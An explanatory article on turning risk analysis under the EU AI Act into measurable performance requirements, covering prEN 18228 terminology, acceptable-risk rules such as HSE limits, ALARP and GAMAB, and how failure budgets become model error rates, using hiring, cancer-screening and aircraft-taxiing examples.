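# From risk analysis to performance requirements for AI systems: acceptable residual risk, discrimination and adversarial attack

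## Hazards, residual risk and requirements: the terms and the procedure

Risk analysis identifies what can go wrong with a product and estimates how likely and how serious the resulting harms would be. Makers of machines and medical devices have done this for decades. They use the results to decide what a product must achieve before it goes on sale, such as how much load a hook must bear or how often an alarm may fail to sound. The European Union's 2024 AI Act extends the method to AI systems it classes as high-risk, including software that employers use to select staff. For these systems too, the analysis should produce numerical limits, such as the share of suitable applicants the software may overlook, the largest permitted difference in that share between women and men, or the share of attempts to trick the software that may succeed.

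The terms used to get from a list of dangers to such a figure come from product safety. The definitions below follow prEN 18228, a draft European standard of May 2026 on risk management for AI systems, as reproduced in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*. A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC wrote the draft.

### The terms

Suppose, for example, that a software company develops a program that ranks job applicants and puts it on the market, which makes the company the *provider*. An employer that uses the program is the *deployer*. The provider trained the program on ten years of past hiring decisions, which left it with a flaw: it ranks applicants with a career gap below equally good applicants without one.

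The flaw is a *hazard*, a potential source of harm. It harms nobody while the program is unused. A *hazardous situation* is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. One arises when an employer uses the program to choose which 80 of 1,000 applications a recruiter will read, and the applicants include a well-qualified woman who spent three years looking after a child. The *harm* occurs if the program leaves her out and nobody reads her application.

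prEN 18228 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or interference with fundamental rights. It adapts this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for people who write safety standards, by adding fundamental rights and removing damage to property and the environment. Such damage still counts where it can lead to harm to people. The draft defines interference very broadly, saying that it "does not require any material or immaterial detriment whatsoever". Someone who looks at another person's private data without consent interferes with the right to privacy even if this has no further consequences. On that reading, a discriminatory ranking harms an applicant even if she would have failed the interview anyway.

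*Risk* is the combination of the probability that a harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The probability covers the whole chain of events, including how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they can still avoid or limit the harm. In the example, it depends on how many qualified people with career breaks apply, how often the program drops them, and how often a recruiter notices. According to a note in the draft, severity need not be a number, so risk need not be calculated by multiplying probability by severity, though engineers often do so where they can.

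A *risk control measure* is anything that lowers a risk, from retraining the program to a warning in the manual. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains once the measures are in place, and a system's residual risks, judged together, make up its *overall residual risk*. The draft defines *acceptable risk* as the level of risk accepted in a given context, based on the current values of society, but this definition doesn't give providers a numerical threshold.

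### The order of the steps

prEN 18228 describes risk management as the continuous work of analysing, evaluating, controlling and monitoring risk over the entire life of a system. In everyday speech "risk analysis" can mean all of this at once. The draft gives analysis, evaluation and control a clause each, and the order is roughly as follows.

1. The provider writes down its *acceptance criteria*, the rules by which it will later judge a residual risk acceptable or not. It needs criteria for the individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk.
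2. In the risk analysis, the provider states what the system is for and how people might foreseeably misuse it (an employer might rank lorry drivers with a program built for office jobs). It then looks for hazards and hazardous situations and estimates the probability and severity of the harms. The result is a list of risks with estimates, and no verdict on any of them.
3. In the risk evaluation, the provider compares each estimate with its criterion and decides whether the risk has to come down.
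4. In risk control, the provider chooses measures, puts them in place, verifies them and evaluates the residual risk.
5. The provider judges the overall residual risk and reviews the whole process. Once the system is on the market it collects information from actual use, which can reopen the analysis.

The criteria come first because a provider that has already seen its test results can set them just below what the system achieves.

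Testing belongs at more than one point in this order. The draft places it between evaluation and control, but VDE's *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), a guide from the German association for electrical engineering, uses it both to find critical risks early and to verify that the system stays within defined limits. The same guide says that providers should consider control measures in this order: safe design, then protective measures, then information and training for users. For the ranking program, safe design would mean retraining it on better data. A protective measure would be to have a recruiter read a sample of the rejected applications. Information would be a warning in the instructions that the ranking is unreliable for people with career breaks, which helps only if somebody reads it and acts on it.

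### From "95% accurate" to a performance requirement

Suppose the provider advertises its program as 95% accurate, and 50 of the 1,000 applicants are qualified. A program that rejects everybody is right about the other 950, so it is 95% accurate. A more useful program shortlists 80 people, of whom 40 are qualified. It misses 10 qualified applicants and lets through 40 unqualified ones, making 50 errors in 1,000, so it is also 95% accurate.

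The two programs differ on other measures. The *false negative rate* is the share of true cases that a system misses. It is 100% for the program that rejects everybody and 20% (10 out of 50) for the useful one. The *false positive rate* is the share of non-cases that a system wrongly flags. It is zero for the program that rejects everybody and about 4.2% (40 out of 950) for the useful one. But the flaw is not visible even in the 20% figure. If 10 of the 50 qualified applicants have a career break, and the program misses 5 of those 10 and 5 of the other 40, the false negative rate is 50% for people with a career break and 12.5% for everyone else.

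A *performance requirement* is a testable statement of what a system must achieve, with a measure, a limit and the conditions under which it holds. For the ranking program it might run like this:

> When the program shortlists 80 of 1,000 people who applied in German or English for an office job, it leaves out at most 10% of the qualified applicants overall and at most 10% of those with a career break. "Qualified" means that two recruiters who had not seen the ranking both judged the person suitable.

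The kinds of job and the languages belong to the *operational domain*, the range of inputs and conditions for which the system is meant to work. Nobody can infer from a passed test how the program would rank lorry drivers. prEN 18228 defines performance as the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose and ties its evaluation to the context of use, neither of which is given with the advertised 95%.

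The clause about career breaks was included because the risk analysis identified that hazard. A provider that skipped the analysis would be unlikely to think of counting those applicants separately. The provider would probably also want separate rates for women and men, since women take career breaks more often. Sex, unlike a career break, defines a *protected group*, which is a group of people who share a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination.

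The test for this requirement rests on the opinion of two recruiters, because nobody observes how the rejected applicants would have done in the job. The recruiters may share whatever prejudice influenced the old hiring decisions. The limit of 10% has to come from an acceptance criterion, not from the test data, and it depends on which control measures count. If the program wrongly rejects 20% of the qualified applicants, and a recruiter rereads the rejected applications and reinstates half of those people, only 10% of the qualified applicants lose their chance. The requirement therefore has to state whether the limit applies to the program alone or to the program together with the recruiter.

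### Articles 9, 10 and 15 of the AI Act

The Act requires the parts of this procedure in three articles, which the European Commission publishes on its *Article 9*, *Article 10* and *Article 15* pages.

Article 9 requires a risk management system throughout the AI system's life. The provider must identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must estimate and evaluate these risks for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, consider findings from monitoring after the sale, and adopt measures to address the risks. The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development, design or adequate technical information.

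Article 9(5) puts design first among the measures, because it calls for eliminating or reducing risks through design as far as technically feasible, and for mitigation and control measures against risks "that cannot be eliminated". It does not expressly put information for the deployer last. VDE's statement that Article 9 sets no priority among the measures is therefore not quite right.

Two provisions matter most for performance requirements. Article 9(5) requires measures such that the residual risk of each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". It does not specify what level is acceptable or who decides; under prEN 18228, the provider decides. Article 9(8) requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose, and these already make up most of a performance requirement.

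Article 10 requires the data sets for training, validation and testing to be relevant to the system's purpose and representative enough for it, with as few errors and gaps as possible. Their statistical properties must suit the groups of people on whom the deployer will use the system. The provider must examine the data for biases likely to affect health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against those it finds.

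To count errors by ethnic origin, a provider has to know people's ethnic origin, but EU data protection law restricts the use of such data. A new Article 4a, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), replaces an earlier paragraph of Article 10 and lets providers process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Among other conditions, other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be insufficient for this purpose, and the provider must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, if not before.

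Article 15 requires the system to maintain an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them in the instructions for use. Robustness here means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Cybersecurity means resilience to outsiders who try to alter the system's use, outputs or performance, for instance by tampering with its training data.

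The word "appropriate" sets no specific requirement by itself, and Article 9 is meant to supply the specifics. None of the three articles states this link outright, but several provisions point to it. Testing under Article 9 has to show compliance with the other requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 10 and 15. Security measures under Article 15 have to be appropriate to the risks. The search for bias under Article 10 concerns the same health, safety and fundamental rights as the risk analysis. VDE also reads the Act this way, and treats data governance, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as areas where the provider must set up risk control measures. For the ranking program, the risk analysis identifies the career-break flaw, Article 10 governs the repair of the training data, and Article 15 governs the error rates that the provider then has to achieve and declare.

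Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, tried to turn such wording into things an assessor can check. They sort the checks into controls, which look at processes and documents, and tests, which measure how a system behaves. Their tests for Article 15 include stress tests with extreme loads, monitoring for shifts in the incoming data, checks of whether a system's reported confidence matches its actual performance, and red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. The list is useful but has no pass marks, so an assessor can confirm that red teaming took place without knowing how many successful attacks would have been too many.

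prEN 18228 does not supply the pass marks either. Under its scope clause, providers must set objective criteria for accepting a risk, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The Act fixes no level of its own. Two competing providers could presumably set different limits for the same kind of program and both satisfy these texts, as long as each can defend its criteria.

### Application dates and the state of the standards

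Providers of high-risk systems do not have to comply with any of this yet, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026 (the Digital Omnibus on AI), in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk rules. Under the text published by the Future of Life Institute, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as ranking job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU product safety law already covers. For some of those products, the Commission is to specify by 2 August 2027 where it will limit Articles 9 to 15 because the product's own legislation protects people at least as well.

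A system that is on the market before the rules start to apply to it is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A ranking program sold to private employers in November 2027 could therefore stay in use unchanged without ever meeting Article 9. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

Lawmakers gave late standards as one reason for the delay. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes harmonised standards as translating legal requirements into technical specifications. Once the Official Journal of the EU has listed a standard, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities take its system to comply with the matching part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, the Commission requested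 the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted a temporary shortcut, explained in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If a draft gets a positive result in the enquiry, the round in which national members and other interested parties comment, it can skip the formal vote. Comments from the enquiry then have to wait for the next version of the standard, so texts are published sooner but with known objections unresolved.

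By late October 2026, only one harmonised standard was out, EN 18286, which covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. The Commission announced its listing on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The rest were unfinished, and the Luxembourg site Portail Qualité lists the drafts closest to the three articles as still under development: prEN 18228 on risk management, prEN 18282 on cybersecurity and prEN 18283 on bias. The bias standard was still a working draft in March, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*.

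How these texts are developed is in dispute. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, whose office investigates maladministration in EU institutions, called on the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The enquiry on prEN 18228 ran until the end of July 2026. iTeh Standards gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date, which would leave providers of Annex III systems about eight months with the finished text before the rules apply to them.

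## What makes a residual risk acceptable

A provider needs a rule for setting its acceptance criteria. Neither the AI Act nor prEN 18228 sets an acceptable level of risk, so the provider will probably borrow a rule from an older industry. Regulators of factories, railways, aircraft and medical devices have used at least half a dozen such rules. Some yield a number, while others yield only an argument that the provider has done enough. Different rules can lead to opposite verdicts on the same system.

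### Fixed ceilings

The simplest rule sets a maximum probability of harm to any one person. The best-known figures come from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). It limits the risk of death per year to 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear the risk for the benefit of society as a whole. Barring exceptional reasons, a risk above the limit is unacceptable whatever the benefits. Below 1 in a million per year, HSE regards the risk as broadly acceptable and doesn't usually ask for further reductions.

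The upper limits are lenient. According to the consultancy Risktec, HSE chose 1 in 1,000 because it was roughly the risk faced by high-risk groups in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing. Construction workers had a risk of about 1 in 21,000 in 1999/2000, and HSE concedes that its limits "rarely bite". HSE also considers factors besides individual risk. Gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Britain, below even the lowest threshold, but HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords were putting tenants at risk to save the cost of simple safety checks.

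HSE proposes a separate limit of 1 in 5,000 per year for accidents at a single major industrial site that could kill 50 or more people at once. It derived this limit from the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament had discussed the risk from them, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements.

The maximum probability that aviation authorities accept for a failure depends on its severity. The severity classes below come from *AC 25.1309-1B*, a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, and the figures come from Sofema Aviation (2024), a training firm.

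| Effect of the failure | It must be | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major: significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | remote | about 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | extremely remote | about 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic: several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | extremely improbable | about 1 in a billion or less |

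The one-in-a-billion figure comes from accident statistics. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from a record of about four accidents per 10 million flight hours involving aircraft systems, a tenth of all accidents. To improve on that record, the target was set at less than one per 10 million hours. A large aircraft was assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and dividing the target among them gives one in a billion per flight hour for each. With 1,000 such conditions, the same target would require one in 10 billion for each.

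The FAA has used such figures since 1982, but only to supplement engineering judgement. It also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

An AI provider could copy this scheme if it had a severity scale for the harms its system can cause. It can use an existing scale for deaths and injuries, but neither HSE's limits nor the aviation classes cover harms such as failing to invite a qualified applicant to an interview.

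### As low as reasonably practicable

Under the ALARP rule (as low as reasonably practicable), a company must keep reducing a risk until the next measure would require a sacrifice grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The test comes from a 1949 English case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. In the passage reproduced in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, the Court of Appeal weighed the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and required the mine owner to show a gross disproportion between the two before stopping. A company must therefore take a measure even if the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the benefit, and it bears the burden of proving that it can stop.

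HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through an example. A chemical plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340, and it will run for 25 years. HSE values a prevented death at £1,336,800 in 2003 prices (twice that for cancer) and a slight injury at £300, with other injuries in between. The expected deaths over the plant's life come to

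20 × £1,336,800 × 0.00001 × 25 = £6,684,

and the injuries bring the total to £9,283. If the company had to balance cost and benefit evenly, it could refuse any measure dearer than that. Instead, HSE multiplies the benefit by a *disproportion factor*, which is unlikely to exceed 10 here. The company may therefore have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk.

The result depends heavily on this factor, and nobody has a firm basis for choosing it. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document on major chemical hazards, lets the factor rise from 1 for low risks to perhaps 10 near the limit of tolerability, but describes the path between these points as "still unclear". The same guidance reduces an ALARP case to two questions: what more could the operator do, and why has it not done it? Neither question sets an acceptable error rate. A provider whose model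 misses 5% of cases passes if the next improvement would be extremely expensive, but fails if a cheap change would halve the misses.

HSE combines ALARP with upper limits on risk. A company cannot use cost–benefit analysis to justify a risk above the limit. Nor can it use the analysis to depart from established good practice, unless its alternative is at least as effective. HSE uses both approaches because analysts working with limits alone tend to assume unrealistic worst cases, while comparing only costs and benefits sets no limit on risk and ignores the view that some hazards are morally unacceptable whatever the benefits.

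*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applies the rule to complex models, including those that support clinical decisions. It defines model risk as the expected consequence of incorrect outputs, which arises only when an output informs an action. The company must document that the remaining risk is tolerable and that reducing it further would be disproportionate.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) says that ALARP may be both too rigorous and too lax for novel technology. It is too rigorous when it requires a maker to keep improving a system that is already free of unreasonable risk. It is too lax when no practicable measure brings the risk down to a level that people would accept. HSE's ceiling addresses the second problem for deaths at work, but the problem remains for an AI provider that adopts ALARP without a ceiling.

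The arithmetic also fails when the possible harm is extreme. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe makes the severity look infinite, and suggests ALARP to ease the problem. It is hard to see how the calculation could help, because no finite cost would be disproportionate to reducing an infinite harm.

### As far as possible

If risk must be reduced "as far as possible", an engineer may not reject a measure because it is expensive, only because it doesn't exist or doesn't work. There is nearly always one more measure to try, so in practice companies stop at the *state of the art*, roughly what competent firms in the field already do. HSE illustrates the problem with the example of furniture makers, who would have to install the technology that keeps medicine factories clinically clean.

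### Comparison with what exists

A provider can avoid putting a price on harm by comparing its system with something people already tolerate. French law requires a new railway system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, a rule known as GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good"). "Globally" refers to the total risk, so one hazard may grow if others shrink enough. GAMAB sets the limit at the old system's failure rate, if that has been measured. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) call the rule GALE and list it among the principles that researchers have borrowed for AI. A similar American rule requires makers of new medical devices to show that they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

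Under the minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) criterion, a new system must not significantly raise the ordinary risk of dying for the group with the lowest death rate. European railway engineers usually take this group to be children between five and fifteen, whose risk they put at about 2 in 10,000 a year. They allow one system to add up to a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000 a year.

A *positive risk balance* requires the system to do less harm overall than the people who would otherwise perform the task. Dong and colleagues consider average human performance a promising benchmark for many AI systems. They cite work on self-driving cars with targets ranging from matching human drivers to a hundredfold improvement on them, and a safety argument for diagnostic systems that used doctors' performance as the benchmark.

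### One diagnostic model under several rules

Suppose a hospital screens 100,000 people a year, of whom 900 have a common cancer and 100 have a rare one. A provider offers a model that finds more cancers than the doctors do, but its training data included few examples of the rare cancer. One missed cancer in five leads to a death that earlier detection would have prevented. All figures are invented, and the last row assumes that the doctor reads each scan without knowing the model's result.

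| Who reads the scans | Common cancers missed | Rare cancers missed | Deaths per year | Risk per person screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 180 of 900 | 20 of 100 | 40 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Model | 90 of 900 | 60 of 100 | 30 | about 1 in 3,300 |
| Both | 40 of 900 | 10 of 100 | 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

Under a positive risk balance, the model may replace the doctors because ten fewer people die. GAMAB also allows this if the hospital counts all cancers together. But Article 9(5) of the AI Act requires a judgement on the residual risk of each hazard as well as on the total. A provider that applies "at least as good" to each type of tumour must reject the model, because it misses 60% of rare tumours, compared with 20% for doctors.

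A defender of the model could reply that nobody knows in advance which tumour they will get. Judged before the scan, the switch cuts everyone's risk of dying from a missed cancer by a quarter, so everyone has a reason to agree to it. This argument works only if anyone could get the rare tumour. If it mostly affects women under 40, they know beforehand that the switch is bad for them, and the benefit to older patients gives them no reason to accept it.

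Whether the residual risk is acceptable also depends on the benchmark. If average doctors miss 200 cancers but the hospital's own specialists miss only 120, the model does better than the average doctors but worse than the specialists.

HSE's ceiling for the public would rule out using the model alone or the doctors alone, because the risk with each exceeds 1 in 10,000. Using both would just pass, at exactly 1 in 10,000, but a hospital that couldn't pay for both would have to stop screening, and more people would die. HSE wrote the figure for risks that an activity imposes on people, whereas a missed cancer is a failure to rescue someone who was already ill. MEM has the same problem. The model exceeds the railway allowance thirtyfold if the 30 deaths are attributed to it, but adds no deaths compared with the doctors.

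Under ALARP the hospital should have both the model and a doctor read each scan. Suppose a doctor's reading costs £20 a scan, or £2 million a year, and adding it to the model prevents 20 deaths. At HSE's doubled value for cancer, preventing those deaths is worth about £53 million, so the hospital has no case for refusing. Suppose a third reader, for another £2 million, would find one more cancer a year. That would prevent 0.2 deaths, a benefit of about £535,000, which is just over a quarter of the cost. The hospital may stop at two readers if the disproportion factor is 3, but has to pay for the third if it is 10. Under "as far as possible" it has to pay in any case, and then consider a fourth reader.

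These sums also leave out false alarms, which extra readers would probably increase. Counting them could change several of the verdicts.

### How the wording of Article 9 changed

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal contained the strictest-sounding of these rules. The test was then in Article 9(4) and is now in Article 9(5).

| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Act as adopted, 2024 |
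|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce risks through design | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" | "as far as technically feasible" |
| Remaining risk | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
| Experts and outside stakeholders | not mentioned | involved "when relevant" | not mentioned |

Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, trace the first wording to EU law on medical devices. That law defines the phrase to mean that companies must reduce risks as far as they can without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. The Commission's proposal left the definition out.

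The omission mattered because the Commission had taken "as far as possible" literally before. In 2010 it objected to ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, which treated the phrase much like ALARP. Under a clarification that followed, device makers in Europe had to reduce all risks "without there being room for economic considerations".

The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to limit Article 9 to risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate through design, development or technical information. The adopted text includes that limit and Parliament's requirement that risks be "reasonably foreseeable", but not Parliament's proposal to weigh risk management measures against a system's potential benefits. The text therefore refers to reasonableness when it defines which risks a provider must identify and address, but not when it requires the provider to judge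 whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### The argument for reasonableness

Fraser and Bello y Villarino published their article in August 2023, while the three institutions were still negotiating. Their case against the first wording runs roughly like this:

1. A provider can always take one more measure against the risks of an AI system, so a duty to reduce risk "as far as possible" has no stopping point of its own.
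2. Providers do have to stop somewhere, and they will not ignore cost when they choose where.
3. If the law forbids them to consider cost, they will do it out of sight.
4. The official stopping point, the state of the art, is vague and may amount to whatever large companies currently do. Those companies can change their practice for commercial reasons.
5. The rule is therefore neither proportionate, since nobody can tell how much work it requires, nor a basis for trust, since the real reasons stay hidden.
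6. Reasonableness, as courts apply it in negligence cases, puts the same considerations in the open. It weighs the likelihood of harm, its severity, the cost of precautions and their effect on the usefulness of the activity.
7. Reasonableness should therefore decide, with doubts resolved in favour of caution.

The evidence for hidden calculations comes from the medical device industry. After the 2010 objection, the group that represents certification bodies reported uncertainty about where companies should stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to put economic considerations in a separate document. For the fourth step, the article cites Google's announcement that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it would accept, to avoid falling behind OpenAI.

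This is good evidence of confusion and evasive paperwork, but it doesn't show that devices became less safe under the literal reading. A supporter of the old wording could argue that companies still spend more on safety when they have to hide their calculations than when they may present them to a regulator.

The usefulness of the activity is the least familiar of the four factors. A speed limit of five kilometres an hour would save lives, but nobody wants to drive that slowly everywhere. Turning down the power of an electrosurgical unit makes it safer, but with too little power it no longer works well enough for the surgeon. Conversely, if a system offers little benefit, its residual risk may be unacceptable even after the provider has done everything technically possible to reduce it.

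The same argument counts against the replacement wording, because "technically feasible" leaves out cost just as "possible" does. Fraser and Bello y Villarino acknowledge this, and say that Parliament's phrase works only if read with the reasonableness provisions elsewhere in its draft. Lawmakers then removed some of those provisions. The article suggests ALARP as a third option, because risk managers already know it and because it favours safety. Under ALARP, the greater the risk, the more disproportionate a cost has to be before a company may refuse it. English judges have taken a similar view, and HSE quotes one who said that cost carries less weight as the risk increases.

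### How much weighing the adopted text allows

Legal scholars disagree about what the new wording permits. Some read the removal of "as far as possible" as allowing an ordinary cost–benefit test, in which a provider adopts a measure only as long as each extra euro spent reduces risk by at least a euro's worth. They can point to Article 1 of the Act, which lists support for innovation among its purposes. This test is less strict than ALARP. The third reader in the hospital example would fail it without any need to decide how large a disproportion factor should be.

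Others map the Act onto HSE's three bands. Prohibited uses of AI would correspond to intolerable risk, the many unregulated systems to broadly acceptable risk, and high-risk systems to the middle band, where a risk is tolerable only once it is as low as reasonably practicable. The parallel is loose because HSE places an activity in a band according to how dangerous it is, while the Act sorts systems mainly by what people use them for. For example, a program for ranking applicants is high-risk however well it works.

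Whether a system's usefulness can justify its risk is even more contentious. Medical device law expressly refers to a balance of benefit and risk, but Article 9 does not, which suggests that lawmakers didn't want one. A possible compromise has two steps. The provider first takes every measure whose reduction in risk justifies the expense and any loss of usefulness. It then weighs the remaining risk against the system's value to society. A cancer detector could then carry more residual risk than a program that decides which employees get a bonus.

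Any such weighing needs a value for the harm, which is the weakest part of the method. HSE can value a serious injury at £20,500 because economists have estimated the human cost, lost output and medical costs. No comparable table exists for an invasion of privacy or a biased ranking, and people disagree about whether anyone may trade a fundamental right against money. The probability estimates are often poor too. HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If a measure exceeds the disproportion limit by less than that factor, the company has not made a compelling case for refusing it, unless its figures were already cautious.

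Comparing costs and harms in money also leaves out who gains and who loses. When a provider omits a measure, it saves the cost and somebody else suffers the harm. The disproportion factor partly compensates for this, but it changes only how much the provider must spend, so the injured person still gets nothing from what the provider saved.

### Who may accept a risk that others bear

Under prEN 18228, the provider in the hospital example decides how many cancers its model may miss, and the patients bear the consequences. The 2021 proposal required providers to communicate residual risks to the "user", which meant the hospital rather than the patients. A patient might at least ask for a human reader, but job applicants usually don't know which program ranked them.

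Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that decisions about acceptable risk need civic legitimacy, which private companies and standards bodies lack. Providers have an interest in resolving every doubt in favour of lower costs. Standards committees are largely made up of people from the technology industry who have little experience of human rights, and civil society groups often lack the money and formal status to take part. The Commission once called judging an acceptable level of risk "an eminently political responsibility". Fraser and Bello y Villarino therefore want regulators to issue guidance on acceptability and affected groups to have a say in it. The Canvey Island decision was political in this way, because elected ministers answered for the level of risk that later became HSE's limit.

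The usual reply is that only providers know how their systems fail, what a further measure would cost and how it would affect performance. No general standard could list a tolerable error rate for every tumour and type of job. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept part of this. They think some sharing of responsibility between public and private bodies is unavoidable, and they see merit in doubts about whether even judges can assess the trade-offs in a complex design.

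The reply is a good reason to let providers estimate the risks, but a weaker reason to let them set the limit, because a provider can know that a model misses 60% of rare tumours without knowing whether patients should have to accept that. HSE divides the work in a similar way. It publishes the ceilings and the value of a prevented death, the company proposes measures and justifies leaving others out, and inspectors challenge that justification. AI regulation could work similarly if authorities published limits for particular uses, such as cancer screening. Companies would still have to supply most of the data the authorities used, so the regulator would need its own experts to check it.

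Consulting the people affected would not settle the matter either, because they don't all want the same thing. Most patients in the example would do better with the model, and a majority might well vote for it. Those prone to the rare tumour would lose the vote and bear the extra deaths. A limit on the risk to any one group would protect them, but somebody with the authority to overrule the majority has to set it.

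Courts may have to review a provider's decision to accept a residual risk after something has gone wrong. People who know that an accident happened tend to overestimate how likely it was beforehand, so a judge may find fault with a provider that made a sensible choice. One remedy would be to borrow the business judgment rule from company law, under which courts look at how directors reached a decision and not at how it turned out. That would be fairer to careful providers, but a provider with complete records could then defend almost any risk limit it had chosen.

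## Deriving an error-rate requirement from an acceptable failure rate

Rules for acceptable risk set limits on harmful events, such as an aircraft taxiing into a closed area, but testers can only count a learned model's wrong answers. Engineers therefore divide the limit for the harmful event among the components that could cause it, then convert the model's share into a limit on an error rate they can measure.

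### Dividing the limit

Engineers usually divide the limit with a *fault tree*, a diagram with the harmful event at the top and the failures that could lead to it underneath, joined by logic gates. Under an OR gate, any one failure is enough, so small probabilities roughly add up. Under an AND gate, all the failures have to occur, so the probabilities multiply, provided the failures are independent. For example, if a pilot overlooks 1 no-entry sign in 100 and a warning system independently misses 1 in 5,000, both miss the same sign once in 500,000. In fog they would tend to fail together, so both would miss the same sign much more often.

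An engineer who knows how often each component fails can work up the fault tree to calculate how often the harmful event will occur. Working down from a limit on the harmful event to limits on the components has no unique answer, because a limit of 10 failures in a million can be split between two components as 5 and 5 or 9 and 1. Dong and colleagues expect engineers to try several splits until they find the most practical one, and to retrain the model or improve other components as they do so. The error rate a model has to meet therefore depends partly on how good the rest of the system is. This is legitimate as long as the limit on the harmful event doesn't change.

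Civil aviation has traditionally calculated failure probabilities only for hardware, because hardware breaks at random, while a faulty program makes the same mistake whenever the same situation comes up. For software, aviation guidelines instead prescribe how rigorously the developer must work, and they require more rigour where a failure would be more severe.

A trained model that has stopped learning behaves like other software in this respect, since the same image always gets the same answer. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, nevertheless assigns it a failure probability. The randomness lies in the images the model happens to receive:

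failure probability = the sum of Pr(x) over all images x that the model gets wrong,

where Pr(x) is the probability that image x is the next one. A model that fails only on snow-covered signs has a high failure probability in Oslo in January and almost none in Dubai, although the software is identical.

### Pai's braking system

Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, applies this to a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a restricted part of an airport. A camera on the aircraft films the scene ahead, a neural network detects no-entry signs, and the system alerts the crew. It can also brake, but Pai considers only the alert.

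Because the pilot is still supposed to see the sign without help, a missing alert counts as "minor", one class below the mildest in the aviation table above, and the limit is 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. Pai takes the system and most of its figures from a 2024 case study by Dmitriev and colleagues, which allots the network 4 missed alerts in 10,000 flights. That is about a tenth of the limit for the assumed four-hour flight, which is 4 in 1,000. An aircraft meets two such signs per flight on average, so Pai halves the network's figure, allowing 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations.

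Pai also corrects the fault tree, in which Dmitriev and colleagues had treated a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function. The network can fail to recognise a sign, and so give no alert, even when nothing in the system has broken down.

The system takes 12 images of each sign. It has to work at taxiing speeds of up to 30 knots (15.4 metres per second) and to detect a sign from at most 85 metres away. The aircraft travels 46 metres during the pilot's reaction time of 3 seconds and another 20 metres while braking at 6 metres per second squared. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the 12 images.

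The software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order, so it misses the sign if at least 7 detections fail. Suppose that each image has the same probability *p* of a miss and that the images are independent. The chance of missing the sign then follows from the binomial formula:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12.

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. For *p* = 0.1 the term for exactly 7 misses is

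792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.0000468,

and the other five terms bring the total to 0.0000502, or about 5 in 100,000. The table gives the result for other miss rates.

| Miss rate per image | Chance of missing the sign | Compared with the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 1 in 2 million | one four-hundredth |
| 10% | about 1 in 20,000 | a quarter |
| 12.4% | about 1 in 5,000 | equal |
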